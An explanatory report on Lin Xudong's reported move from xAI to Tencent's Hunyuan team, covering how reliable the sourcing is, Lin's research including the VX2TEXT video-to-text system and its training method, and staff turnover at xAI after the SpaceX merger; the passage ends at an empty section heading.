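# Lin Xudong's move from xAI to Tencent's Hunyuan team

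## Who moved where, and how well is it established?

Lin Xudong (蔺旭东), who publishes in English as Xudong Lin, researches multimodal AI, which covers models that work with images, video and sound as well as text. On August 19, 2026, Yang Liang (杨亮) of the Chinese technology news site DoNews reported that Lin had left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and joined the Chinese internet company Tencent. In the article, *xAI多模态理解负责人蔺旭东加入腾讯混元*, Yang described Lin as xAI's head of multimodal understanding and gave Lin's new title as head of algorithms for multimodal content generation at Hunyuan, Tencent's AI model team.

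Yang attributed the news to a tip but did not name the source. Neither the companies nor Lin appear to have commented publicly, so the move is unconfirmed. The two job titles also point to different work. Understanding means taking in a picture or video and answering questions about it, usually in text, while generation means making the picture or video.

### The two companies

Musk's xAI makes the Grok models. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and the AI business has since also used the name SpaceXAI. Lin was one of many to leave. Half of xAI's founding team had left by that February, according to Fortune's *X-odus* (2026), and Wayt, in *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, counted more than 50 departures since the acquisition among the researchers and engineers working on Grok.

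Tencent, based in Shenzhen, owns the social media platform WeChat and the chatbot Yuanbao. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 Tencent was letting selected Yuanbao users choose between its own Hunyuan model and one from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek. The Hunyuan family dates from 2023, according to KrASIA's *Tencent ups its AI game with a flurry of releases*. Hunyuan is the name of both the models and the team that builds them, and newer models use the short form Hy.

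Yao Shunyu runs this work. Yao led the development of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) at OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says*. On July 24, 2026, less than four weeks before the news about Lin, Tencent merged its language-model and multimodal departments into one Foundation Model Department under Yao, according to Caixin's *Tencent Folds Multimodal, LLM Teams Into New AI Unit* (2026). At the end of August, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Hy4 Preview* that Hunyuan's new main language model still accepted only text. Hy4 gained visual understanding in the release that Dotson (2026) covered in early November in *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model*.

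### Describing a clip and making one

On the day of the news, the commentary outlet Zimu AI (字母AI) explained Lin's specialty using the example of a dog beside a swimming pool jumping into the water. The business site TMTPost (钛媒体) carried the piece under the title *姚顺雨重整腾讯多模态路线*. The same example can be used to explain the rest of the vocabulary.

Language models read and write tokens, which are pieces of words turned into numbers. A video contains no words, so before a model can describe a five-second clip of the dog, software cuts each frame into small squares and turns each square into numbers that the model can process alongside text. According to the Zimubang (字母榜) article *周畅庞天宇离职，多模态生成失宠了吗？* (2026), a frame of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, makes 16 × 16 = 256 tokens, and a frame of 336 by 336 pixels makes 576.

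Each frame adds more tokens. At two frames a second, the clip has ten frames and, at the smaller size, 2,560 tokens. At 24 frames a second, it has 120 frames and 30,720 tokens, twelve times as many. The computation needed for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others, grows with the square of the number of tokens, so it increases 144-fold. This is why developers of video models put so much effort into skipping frames and compressing tokens.

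The model can pick out a dog, a leap and a pool from the picture tokens, and a splash from the soundtrack. It then writes its answer, "a dog jumps into a swimming pool", one text token at a time. Anyone who has watched the clip can check the answer.

In the reverse task, a user types the sentence and wants the clip. Image and video generators mostly rely on diffusion, in which the program starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by the sentence, until a dog and a pool emerge. Nobody can mark the result right or wrong in the same way, because many clips fit the sentence and viewers disagree about which is best. Zimubang reports that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, has a team of at least a thousand people rating material for its video generator, Seedance.

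Developers train both kinds of model in two stages. In pre-training, they train the describing model to predict the next piece of data in a huge collection of text, images and video, and it learns what dogs, pools and jumps look like. They train the generator to remove noise that they have added to captioned clips. Post-training uses much less data, which developers choose for a purpose. They train the describer to answer the question someone asked, such as whether the dog jumped or fell, and reward the generator for clips that people prefer, such as those in which the dog still has four legs when it surfaces.

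Understanding and generation are different enough that companies tend to put them in separate teams. A multimodal researcher at Hunyuan told the Chinese outlet 36Kr, in remarks quoted by Zimubang, that understanding usually sits with the language-model team while generation is relatively independent. Musk's SpaceX has a similar division, and its advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff* is for a separate Imagine team that works on images and video. But the skills overlap. If a dog changes breed halfway through a generated clip, the generator has failed to keep track of what is in the scene, and better drawing will not fix that. Zimu AI's explanation of why Tencent would want Lin starts from this kind of failure, but it is the outlet's own inference, and no one at Tencent has given a reason for the hire.

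### What the news rests on

DoNews published its report at 8:40 a.m. on August 19. Yang introduced it with the phrase 据爆料, roughly "according to a tip", and wrote that Lin had "already" joined Tencent, so Lin's first working day there is unknown. Yang also wrote that Lin started at xAI in November 2025 and stayed about ten months. Even from November 1, ten full months would end after the article appeared, so the figure must be rounded up. If it is roughly right, Lin changed jobs in the summer of 2026 with hardly a break.

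The tip may have circulated somewhere before that morning, but no earlier report has come to light.

Zimu AI's commentary followed at 11:36. It credited unnamed "media reports" for the hire and cited no source of its own. Most of the article treated the hire as a fact, but one passage called it a rumour (传闻). The portals ifeng, 36Kr and Sina ran the same text, so a search for Lin's name brings up several pages that look like separate reports but are copies of one second-hand commentary. None of this independently confirms the move, which for practical purposes has a single source.

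A better test came the same day from Yicai, a Chinese business news group with a source close to Tencent. Yicai Global's *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan’s Multimodal AI Team, Source Says* (2026) covers personnel changes in the team Lin had reportedly joined, but does not name Lin. It reports that Bo Liefeng, the former head of the multimodal department, will likely change roles, that Tian Yonglong, another former OpenAI researcher, has joined, and that Zhong Zhao, who headed the text-to-image and text-to-video algorithms, has left. It even mentions a researcher who returned to Tencent from the video company Kling and went to the games business instead.

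The omission is a reason for some caution about the report, or about how senior the post is, but it is not evidence that the hire did not happen. Yicai's source was well informed on at least one point. The source expected Tian to become the de facto head of Hunyuan's multimodal work, and three weeks later Chinese media reported that Tian had the job, in a story that TechNode (2026) summarised in English. Somebody who knew that much, and who mentioned a hire by the games division, might have been expected to mention a recruit from xAI. But the source may have been talking only about senior people, and Lin may not have counted as one.

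Later coverage of the team does not settle it either. The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, wrote about Tian's promotion on September 9 in an article that 东方财富网 reposted as *腾讯混元团队更迭* (2026), and Zimubang covered arrivals and departures at Hunyuan in November. Neither piece mentions Lin, but both were about other people, so these omissions are weaker evidence than Yicai's.

Other recent appointments at Hunyuan are better documented. Tencent announced Yao's. Tian announced the move in person on July 8, according to The Paper. Pang Tianyu, who led Hunyuan's work on multimodal reinforcement learning, announced the move in a recruitment post on the social network Xiaohongshu on January 29, and Zimubang gave the exact start date, February 4. There is no such announcement for Lin. Even the departure of Hu Han, Tencent's previous head of multimodal understanding, was reported with slightly more checking.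 钛媒体's *腾讯混元多模态理解负责人胡瀚离职创业，原团队或将聚焦世界模型*, a news brief from July, notes that Tencent had not responded by the time of publication, while Yang mentions no request for comment.

The main reason to believe the report is its detail. Yang gave an exact title, the months of each job, and a biography, part of which anyone can check. Lin's personal web page, as archived in November 2024, gives the same name in both scripts, the same universities (Tsinghua and Columbia), and research at Facebook and Tencent's former AI Lab. But those details were already public, so Yang could have found them without a tip. The page doesn't list the Google DeepMind job that Yang says Lin started in January 2024, and it doesn't mention xAI or a new job at Tencent. It still says "On the job market" and was probably out of date when it was archived. The page therefore confirms Lin's identity but not where Lin works now.

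The hire probably took place. The report is specific, and the person is real and has the right background. Either company could also easily have corrected a false story in the months since, though this is only modest evidence because companies often leave personnel stories alone. The reported job title is less certain than the hire, because it comes from the same tip and a source can easily be right about a job but wrong about its scope.

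### Two uncertain titles

The title at xAI is also ambiguous. Yang's Chinese word for "head", 负责人, literally means "the person responsible" and can describe the leader of a department or of a handful of people. For example, according to Zimu AI, Hu Han first ran all development of Hunyuan's multimodal models at Tencent and later ran one line of research inside a group of the language-model department. The outlet uses 负责人 for the later, much smaller job.

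Formal titles at xAI do little to clarify Lin's role. SpaceXAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a job advertisement for "Multimodal Understanding", describes the company's structure as flat, with leadership going to people who show initiative. The phrase in Lin's reported title is therefore a real label at the company. But Hexiang Hu, a researcher at SpaceXAI, also claims a lead role in the area. According to a public CV, Hu has been "Multimodal Lead" for Grok since June 2026, responsible for the multimodal data and training of Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.6 in August. If Yang's dates are right, Lin was still at the company for at least part of that time. The two may have led different parts of the work, Lin may have handed over a role before leaving, or the tipster may have exaggerated the title. No public evidence establishes which explanation is correct, or shows that Hu replaced Lin.

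The Tencent title is also vague about Lin's responsibilities. It refers to algorithms, which suggests the methods for building and training generators, but leaves open whether Lin also controls data, computing power or products. Nobody has published Lin's pay, rank, team size or manager. Such details do leak in China's AI industry. Zimubang, for example, reported the grade of ByteDance's former multimodal chief Zhou Chang and an annual pay package in eight figures. Tian now heads Hunyuan's multimodal work and reports to Yao, so Lin could plausibly report to Tian, but that is a guess from the organisation chart, and no report places Lin on it.

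Of the two posts that had just come free, Zhong Zhao's, which covered text-to-image and text-to-video algorithms, is much closer to Lin's reported job in generation. Yang mentions Hu Han's departure right after Lin's new title, which may leave a reader thinking that Lin took Hu Han's place, but Hu Han worked on understanding. No source connects Lin's appointment with Zhong Zhao's old post, however, and Tencent may well have divided up the work differently after the merger.

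### A specialist in understanding, hired for generation

By Yang's account, Tencent recruited xAI's head of multimodal understanding for a different role, which is odd because Tencent had just lost its own head of multimodal understanding. The research interests Lin lists on the stored web page include multimedia content understanding, representation learning and video analysis, but not generation.

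Some of the oddness may come from the labels. Yang also says Lin trained both understanding and generation models at xAI, though the Chinese sentence is too clumsy to support a close reading. SpaceXAI's job advertisement makes the claim more plausible. Under the heading "Multimodal Understanding", the company seeks people to advance "understanding and generation" across image, video, audio and text. The work runs from training the tokenizer (the component that turns a picture into tokens) through pre-training to post-training. A person in that role could have spent a good deal of time on generation. The advertisement does not mention Lin, and it describes what a team might do, so it does not establish what Lin did.

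Researchers also move from image generation to language models. Before becoming multimodal lead for Grok, Hexiang Hu led image work on Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. According to Hu's CV, the two roles overlapped for about a month. So at xAI, leading image generation was sufficient preparation for leading the multimodal training of a language model.

Tian's arrival may also have affected Lin's title. In July, Tencent had already assigned Tian to vision-language models, which take in images and answer in text. That would have left no similar opening for Lin, a second specialist in understanding, while Zhong's departure had left generation short of a leader. Lin's title may therefore reflect which job was open. Zimu AI favors a broader explanation, that Tencent chose Lin because it wants generators that understand what they are drawing. Both explanations fit the only title that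 has leaked, but they imply quite different directions for Tencent's research.

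## What had Lin worked on before Tencent?

Lin's career up to about 2023 is fairly easy to check because most of it led to papers with named co-authors. Only press reports cover the years at Google DeepMind and xAI.

### Tsinghua, Columbia and the internships

Lin studied mathematics and physics at Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to Lin's web page, and graduated in 2018, according to Yang. Lin began research there under Jiwen Lu and Jie Zhou, and was first author of their joint paper *Deep Variational Metric Learning* at the 2018 European Conference on Computer Vision. Metric learning trains a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images of similar things get similar lists. Yang names "embedding learning" as one of Lin's research interests, probably meaning work of this kind.

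Lin then moved to Columbia University for a doctorate in computer science under Shih-Fu Chang. No source gives the date Lin finished. A speaker biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, describes Lin as a fifth-year doctoral candidate with more than 20 publications. If Lin started in autumn 2018, the fifth year would have ended in mid-2023. Lin's page fits this timing. It lists a workshop as "to appear" at a June 2024 conference, so Lin wrote that entry before then, and perhaps before starting at Google, which would explain why the page doesn't mention Google.

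Outside Columbia, Lin's page lists research with B.S. Manjunath at the University of California, Santa Barbara, work at Tencent AI Lab, and two summers at Facebook AI Research. The acknowledgments in one of the Facebook papers confirm that Lin was an intern there. Only Yang reports an internship at Google, which does not appear on Lin's page.

### An earlier spell at Tencent

Before 2026, Lin had already worked with Lin Ma and Wei Liu at Tencent AI Lab, a research group that Tencent closed in March of that year. The three of them and Chang wrote *Context-Gated Convolution*, which appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2020. A convolution is a small filter that a network slides across an image to pick out local patterns such as edges. The filter covers only a small patch at a time, and "context-gated" means that the wider context controls what the filter responds to.

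Wei Liu is Liu Wei (刘威), who later ran Hunyuan's multimodal work. Liu directed computer vision at the AI Lab, then became one of Hunyuan's founders and its chief AI scientist. Lin had therefore once worked with a founder of the team that Lin reportedly joined, but Liu had left long before then. Liu founded a Singapore start-up, Video Rebirth, in October 2024 and raised $50 million for a rival to OpenAI's video generator Sora, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tencent AI Veteran Raises Funds for Rival to OpenAI Sora* (2025). Hu Han took over Liu's job in January 2025, according to Zimu AI, and had also left by the time of Lin's reported hire. Lin may still have known other people at Tencent, but no source connects the internship with the new job.

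### Papers on understanding video

Lin's page lists nine papers, and Lin is the first or joint first author of six. Nearly all are about recognising or finding things in images and video. One of the Facebook papers, *Learning To Recognize Procedural Activities with Distant Supervision* (2022), is about recognising activities that consist of several steps. "Distant supervision" means that the training labels come from an existing source, so nobody has to label each video by hand. Other papers are about extracting events from news video and articles, or finding the object in a video that a sentence refers to.

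None of the nine papers is about making pictures or video for people to look at. One title from 2019 includes the word "generating", but the system generates motion cues that help it recognise actions. Yang lists "generative models" among Lin's interests, though the page does not. The difference may be due to what the models generate. Lin's doctoral work usually produced text, and Underline's biography calls it "video-based text generation".

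The best example is VX2TEXT, a system from one of the Facebook internships and the only paper that Yang and Zimu AI name.

### How VX2TEXT turned a video into words

By 2021, language models such as Google's T5 handled text well but could not take in video. Other researchers had tried to connect the two by building special modules, or by training a joint model for weeks on millions of examples. In *VX2TEXT*, Lin, Bertasius and colleagues (2021) used a simpler method, turning the video and its soundtrack into words and giving those words to T5. The name stands for "video plus x to text", where x can be speech, other sound or text.

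The system starts with an existing network for recognising actions, trained on Kinetics, a collection of video clips labelled with 400 actions such as "driving car" and "tossing salad". The network takes in 32 frames and gives each action a probability. A second network does the same for sound, using 527 categories such as "alarm" and "slosh" from a collection called AudioSet.

During training, the system uses one random stretch of 32 frames from each video. In tests, it uses ten stretches spread evenly across the video and pools the predictions. It then passes on 12 action names and 6 sound names. Lin and colleagues found these numbers by trial and error. They first varied the number of actions with the sound left out, then kept 12 actions and varied the number of sounds.

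Next, the system converts each name into vectors, the lists of numbers that T5 uses to represent words. It does this with a table, W, that has one row for each category. If c is a vector with a 1 in the position of the chosen category and 0 everywhere else, the conversion is

e = Wᵀc

which amounts to looking up the row for that category. The longest action name takes up 13 tokens and the longest sound name 15, and the system pads the shorter names to the same length. The 18 names therefore fill 12 × 13 + 6 × 15 = 246 positions, about a tenth of the 2,560 tokens in the ten-frame clip of the dog.

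T5's encoder receives a token for the task (such as "answer" or "caption"), followed by any text that comes with the video, the action names and the sound names, with separators between them. It relates all these items to one another as it would the words of a sentence, so the model needs no special module for combining sight and sound. The decoder then generates the output one token at a time, taking into account the tokens it has already generated.

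For a multiple-choice question, the encoder also receives the possible answers, and the system picks the one the decoder gives the highest probability. The same design can therefore write captions, answer questions and converse about a video. Yang and Zimu AI mention only captions.

In Zimu AI's example, the video part outputs "dog", "jump" and "swimming pool", while the audio part outputs the sound of a splash. This conveys the idea but overstates the video network's flexibility. The network chose whole actions from a list of 400, so it could output "dog" only as part of an action's name. Lin and colleagues added a detector that names objects for two of their three tests, though.

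### Training through a choice of words

The hard part was training the whole system at once. A network learns by gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each of its internal numbers would change the error in the final answer. Picking the top 12 names from a list gives the action network no gradient it can learn from. A tiny change in the probabilities almost always leaves the same 12 names in place, so the answer doesn't change, and in the rare case where two names swap places, it changes abruptly.

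Lin and colleagues trained the action network as well as T5, because the network had learned from one collection of videos and they wanted to use it on others, including television series. Always passing only the top names to T5 also discards the alternatives that the network rated nearly as likely.

Their solution has two parts. The first is to choose the names at random, with more probable names more likely to come up. For each category, the system draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

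g = −ln(−ln u)

which statisticians call Gumbel noise. It adds g to the logarithm of the category's probability, p, and keeps the K categories with the highest scores. Suppose that there are only three categories, A, B and C, and that K is 2:

| Category | p | ln p | u | g | Score (ln p + g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.2 | −0.48 | −1.17 |
| B | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.7 | 1.03 | −0.17 |
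| C | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.5 | 0.37 | −1.24 |

B has the highest score and comes first, although A was more probable. A comes second, and C narrowly misses out.

The formula makes each category come up exactly as often as it should. The quantity −ln u behaves like a random waiting time with an average of 1. Ranking the categories by score, highest first, is the same as ranking them by (−ln u)/p, lowest first. Each category therefore gets a random time that averages 1/p, which is 2 for A and 5 for C, and the shortest time ranks first. In this example the times are about 3.2 for A, 1.2 for B and 3.5 for C.

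In a race of this kind, each category's chance of coming first is exactly p. How long a category has already been running doesn't affect how much longer it will take. Once B has finished, it is as if A and C were starting again, and A's chance of coming next is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 71%. This is the same as drawing names from a weighted lottery without putting the winners back. Over many draws, C gets into the top two about 49% of the time. If the system always took the two most probable categories, T5 would never receive C.

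Random choice alone does not solve the problem of gradients, because the system still keeps some names and drops others. The second part of the solution, the straight-through estimator, treats the choice differently in the two directions of the calculation. On the way forward, when the system produces its answer, it uses the names it actually picked. On the way back, when it works out the gradients, it replaces the hard choice with a smooth one, in which category c has the weight

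exp(ln p(c) + g(c)) / Σ exp(ln p(c′) + g(c′))

where the sum runs over all the categories. In the example, the weights are 0.22 for A, 0.58 for B and 0.20 for C. Unlike the list of picks, they shift a little whenever the probabilities shift. Raising ln p for B by 0.01 raises B's weight by about 0.0024 (0.58 × 0.42 × 0.01), and A and C lose that amount between them. If a larger weight for B would have reduced the error, the action network learns to give B a higher probability the next time it sees a similar clip.

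The resulting gradient is only an approximation, because it is calculated as if T5 had received the smooth mixture. To test whether it was good enough, Lin and colleagues compared the full system with a version in which they froze the action and sound networks and trained only T5. The full system did better both at answering questions about television clips and at conversations about videos. A third version, which skipped the words and used a single trainable layer to convert the networks' raw predictions into vectors for T5, did worst.

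Training could also change the table W, and with it the meaning of the names. Lin and colleagues looked at which words tended to appear in the system's captions with each category, excluding words already in the transcript. Broad categories kept their meaning, so "kissing" went with "kiss", but narrower ones drifted. "Tossing salad" went with "kitchen" and "table", "situp" with "couch" and "bed", and the sound category "explosion" with "police". Sit-ups are presumably rare in television series, and the system had learned a more useful meaning for that label.

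### Results on television clips

Lin and colleagues compared VX2TEXT with several earlier systems, most importantly HERO. HERO was first trained for about three weeks on 7.6 million samples of video with text. VX2TEXT had no such pretraining and took 12 to 20 hours to train for each task on 32 graphics processors.

Two of the tests used clips from six television series, together with transcripts of the dialogue. TVQA has 152,500 multiple-choice questions with five possible answers each. TVC is a captioning test scored by CIDEr, which measures how many phrases a caption shares with captions written by humans and gives more weight to unusual phrases.

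| System | Video-and-text samples in pre-training | TVQA, correct answers | TVC, CIDEr score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERO | 7.6 million | 73.6% | 0.500 |
| HERO | None | 70.3% | 0.437 |
| Best other earlier system | None | 72.7% | 0.454 |
| VX2TEXT | None | 75.0% | 0.483 |

When neither model was pre-trained on video, VX2TEXT was clearly better than HERO at both tasks. Against the pre-trained HERO, the results were closer. VX2TEXT led by 1.4 percentage points on the TVQA test questions, but by only 0.1 of a point on the separate validation questions (74.9% against 74.8%). On captions, the pre-trained HERO was ahead on all four reported measures. Roughly matching HERO without the three weeks of pre-training still saved considerable time.

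"None" in the table means that VX2TEXT did no joint pre-training on video and text, but T5 had already learned from large amounts of text, and the action and sound networks from large labelled collections. The system needed little further training because most of its parts already existed. The object detector, which Lin and colleagues did not train with the rest of the system, also contributed to the scores in both columns, so these results are not a pure test of their training method.

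The third test, AVSD, consists of conversations about videos, in which the system answers questions from someone who has not seen the video. VX2TEXT beat earlier systems on every measure when all of them had the same inputs. When it was also given a human-written caption of the video, its CIDEr score was 1.605, against 1.357 for the best earlier system. Lin and colleagues also write that VX2TEXT without the caption outperformed an earlier system, MTN, that had it. In their table, this is true of only two of the seven measures: CIDEr (1.357 against 1.249) and one other, by a margin of 0.001. MTN was ahead on the other five.

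Lin and colleagues built a version of VX2TEXT without the decoder. It used a new output layer to choose among the five options instead of writing an answer. The largest difference in the paper came when they used only a tenth of the TVQA training questions. The original version got 64.1% right and the version without a decoder got 34.2%, while guessing would give 20%.

They attribute the gap to common-sense knowledge in the decoder, which T5 had learned from text. This is plausible, but the second version both lost that knowledge and needed a new output layer trained from scratch on few examples. Either change could have hurt it, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

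A system that writes text can also train on more than one task, which improved the results further. Lin and colleagues trained one version to answer a question, generate a question from its answer, and then answer the generated question, with a penalty if the results differed from the originals. This version reached 66.1% with a tenth of the data, and with half the data it beat the version without a decoder that had trained on all of it.

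### What a list of labels leaves out

The design's weakness is that little of the video reaches the language model. Twelve choices from a list of 400 can carry at most 12 × log₂ 400, or about 104 bits of information, and six choices from a list of 527 can carry at most another 54. Apart from the transcript and any object names, T5 therefore receives at most about 158 bits of information on the video's images and sound, equivalent to about 20 characters of ordinary computer text.

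If two videos produce the same labels in the same order, and the accompanying text is the same, T5 receives identical input and has to give the same answer for both. Its answer can't reflect the dog's colour, the side it jumped from, or the writing on a sign beside the pool unless a label covers that detail. Training can give a label a more useful meaning, as it did with "situp", but the number of labels stays the same. The method also has no obvious use for generating video from labels, because 18 category names don't specify details that a generator has to settle, such as the dog's colour and the position of every leg.

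Later models avoid the list by feeding visual features directly into the language model. Tencent's Hunyuan-Large-Vision, for example, has an image network with a billion parameters and a connector linking it to the language model, according to The Decoder's *Tencent's Hunyuan-Large-Vision sets a new benchmark as China's leading multimodal model*. This design resembles the option that did worst in Lin and colleagues' comparison, but it is more elaborate, and their version started from the networks' category predictions rather than detailed image features.

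The difference in training probably explains much of the reversal. T5 had already been trained on text, so words were a good choice for a team with a modest amount of video to train on. A language model has to learn from examples what unfamiliar visual vectors represent, and Tencent refined its image network with more than a trillion multimodal text samples. VX2TEXT was probably a clever solution to the conditions of 2021. It is evidence that Lin could design and train a multimodal system, but little evidence of how Tencent would build one in 2026.

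Lin seems to have pursued the same efficiency in some later papers, including *Towards Fast Adaptation of Pretrained Contrastive Models for Multi-channel Video-Language Retrieval* (2023) and *Training-free Deep Concept Injection Enables Language Models for Video Question Answering*, both as first author. Judging by the titles, the common idea is to adapt existing models to work with video with little extra training. On the web page, Lin sums up the aim as "upgradable" multimodal AI (typing error corrected).

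### Google DeepMind and xAI

Lin's next two jobs were at companies that train very large models from scratch. Yang reports that Lin was at Google DeepMind from January 2024 to October 2025 and worked on multimodal pre-training and post-training for Gemini, Google's main family of models. Zimu AI's account is similar but adds no evidence of its own. Neither article specifies which version of Gemini Lin worked on or which part of the work Lin did, which could have been anything from preparing video data to designing the training.

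Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) could confirm that Lin worked on Gemini. It dates from July 2025, when Lin would have been at the company, and credits well over a thousand people, but it is unconfirmed whether Lin is one of them. A credit would show only that Lin contributed something, because the list of names doesn't show what each person did. The report does list Hexiang Hu, who was multimodal lead for Grok by the summer of 2026, so Lin would not have been the only person to go from Gemini to Grok.

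By Yang's dates, Lin had finished the doctorate two or three years before joining xAI in November 2025. That is early to run a large department but not to lead a small group, so it slightly favours the more modest reading of the title "head of multimodal understanding". No source credits Lin with a specific part of any Grok model.

These later years are probably more valuable to Tencent, because many researchers have published on video and language but few have helped train models on the scale of Gemini or Grok. Outsiders also know the least about them. The most recent dated paper on Lin's page is from 2023, three years before the reported move, and any work Lin has done since to improve generated video is not public.

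## What was happening at xAI when Lin left?

According to Yang, Lin worked at xAI from November 2025 until the summer of 2026. Eight of the 11 researchers who founded the company with Musk were still there when Lin arrived. All eight had left by the end of March, and by then SpaceX owned xAI.

### A new owner and a new name

SpaceX bought xAI in an all-stock deal on February 2, 2026. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026), so xAI was a fifth of the combined company. In January, Musk's carmaker Tesla had invested $2 billion in xAI at a valuation of about $230 billion. Musk was on both sides of both deals, so neither price shows what an independent buyer would have paid.

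Musk said the purpose of the merger was to build data centers in orbit. Fortune also reported a simpler explanation from sceptics, that xAI needed enormous sums for chips and electricity and SpaceX could supply them. The AI business, which by then included the social network X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion.

xAI's name changed in stages. On May 6, Musk wrote on X that xAI would stop being a separate company and become SpaceXAI, and a statement on xAI's website used the new name the same day, according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). The full rebranding followed in July. In October, after Lin's reported move, the business was renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, so articles about the same team use three different names.

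### Four teams and their leaders

Nine days after the sale, Musk told staff that xAI would have four main areas, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). Three were Grok, including its voice product; Coding; and Imagine, the image and video generator. The fourth was Macrohard, whose name is a joke about Microsoft, a project to build agents that could do the work of a whole software company.

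None of the four areas was called multimodal understanding. Companies usually group such work with their language models, so Lin's group may have been part of the first area, but no source identifies which area it belonged to.

Reuters reporters Juby Babu and Krystal Hu listed the people expected to lead the areas: Aman Madaan for Grok, Manuel Kroiss for Coding, Guodong Zhang for Imagine and Toby Pohlen for Macrohard. Kroiss, Zhang and Pohlen were co-founders, and all three left within seven weeks. Pohlen left first, weeks after taking over Macrohard. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* that the project had reportedly gone on "pause". Zhang left in early March and Kroiss later that month.

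SpaceX managers filled some of the gaps. Michael Nicolls, a senior vice president at SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service, became xAI's president in April. In June a Starlink engineer, Jack Garabedian, took over the human data team, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). That team includes hundreds of experts who train Grok in subjects from finance to science. Anyone working on Grok's post-training in the summer of 2026 therefore probably dealt with new managers, though nobody has reported who managed Lin.

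### Who left, and where they went

Three co-founders had left before Lin arrived: Kyle Kosic in 2024, and Christian Szegedy and Igor Babuschkin in 2025. Greg Yang left in January 2026 for health reasons. Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, and Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, announced their departures within a day of each other in February, bringing the total to six. Fortune, which counted Musk as a twelfth founder, reported that half the founding team had left. Zihang Dai left at about the same time as Zhang, and Ross Nordeen, the last of the 11 co-founders other than Musk, left on March 27.

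Wayt's count of more than 50 departures, published in The Information in mid-May, excludes the co-founders. It averages roughly one departure every two days over about three and a half months. The figure combines layoffs, firings and resignations, and Wayt's summary does not give the share of each. If Yang's dates are right, Lin left too late to be counted. No outlet appears to have published a newer total between May and Lin's reported move.

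Much less is known about who left the multimodal side. The clearest case is Zhang, who headed Imagine. Fortune named Hang Gao among several members of the technical staff who announced their departures in early February, but did not mention Gao's team.

Stocktwits' *SpaceX Faces Talent Drain As 50+ xAI Staff Reportedly Exit For Meta* names Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab among the most active recruiters of former xAI staff. Its claim that all 50 or more left "to join other tech firms" is overstated, because the total includes people xAI dismissed. Among the co-founders, Kosic joined OpenAI and Babuschkin started a venture capital firm. None of these known destinations is a Chinese company, so Lin's reported move to Tencent is unusual for someone leaving xAI.

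### Who stayed

Many people with backgrounds like Lin's were still at xAI in June. When SpaceX went public that month, Zimubang's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026) profiled Chinese engineers who had stayed, including three who worked on multimodal AI.

Ronghang Hu joined xAI from Meta in November 2025, the same month as Lin. At Meta, Hu had worked on the Segment Anything models, which outline objects in images and video. Long Zhao joined the Imagine team from Google DeepMind and had earlier been joint first author of the paper on VideoPrism, a Google model for understanding video. Ze Liu had been at xAI since April 2024, and Liu's work included Grok's vision, the video generator in Imagine and pre-training for voice.

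Zhao and Liu show that xAI moved specialists in image and video understanding into generation, so Lin's reported change of field at Tencent would not have been unusual at xAI.

Lin is not one of the three, although by Yang's dates Lin was still at xAI. (Bill Yuchen Lin, whom Zimubang also profiles, is a different person who works on language models.) A head of multimodal understanding would have been an obvious choice for such an article. The omission is consistent with Lin Xudong having led a small group, but Zimubang was picking examples and did not claim to list everyone.

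The share sale gave people a reason to stay at least until June. Zimubang points out that xAI pays engineers partly in stock, which became SpaceX stock in the merger and could now be sold on a public market. People who left kept the shares they had already earned but stopped earning more. Nobody has reported what shares Lin held or gave up.

### What xAI released

During Lin's time there, xAI put out a steady series of image, video and voice products:

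| Date | Release | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| November 17, 2025 | Grok 4.1 | By xAI's account, better multimodal understanding and reasoning, and fewer factual errors |
| February 1, 2026 | Imagine 1.0 | Video generation and editing, with better sound |
| March 2026 | Imagine templates | Ready-made styles for pictures, such as a Japanese cartoon style called Chibi |
| April 2026 | Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | Spoken conversation and transcription |
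| By mid-June 2026 | Imagine Quality Mode | Better pictures, clearer lettering inside them and more control for the user |
| August 5, 2026 | Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 | A new version of the voice model |

The company also released new general models, ending with Grok 4.5 on July 8 and Grok 4.6 on August 12, a week before the news about Lin.

No source credits Lin with any of these releases. Lin can't have had much of a role in the first, Grok 4.1, because it was already answering some users' questions on November 1, so xAI had largely finished it by the time Lin could have started. Zimubang names Zhao as a core contributor to both Imagine 1.0 and Quality Mode. It also describes Imagine 1.0 as xAI's formal entry into video, though Imagine had been making six-second clips since July 2025.

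Most of the products in the table make images, video or speech. The table gives little indication of how much work went into understanding, because improvements in understanding rarely become separate products. If Grok gets better at reading a chart or following a video, the improvement is included in the next general model. Lin's work could have been in several versions of Grok without any public record of it.

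xAI measured Imagine's success partly by volume. In February it said that it had created six times as many images as Nano Banana, Google's popular image generator, according to Babu and Hu. That figure says nothing about quality, and some of the images had already caused a scandal. Late in 2025, users had flooded X with sexual images that Grok had made of real people without their consent, and some allegedly showed children. Officials in the United States, Britain, the European Union and several Asian countries called for action against Grok or a temporary ban, as Curry (2026), in *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*, reported. xAI said that it had changed Grok to block such images. No source connects Lin with the image generator's safeguards or with the scandal.

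### Why people left

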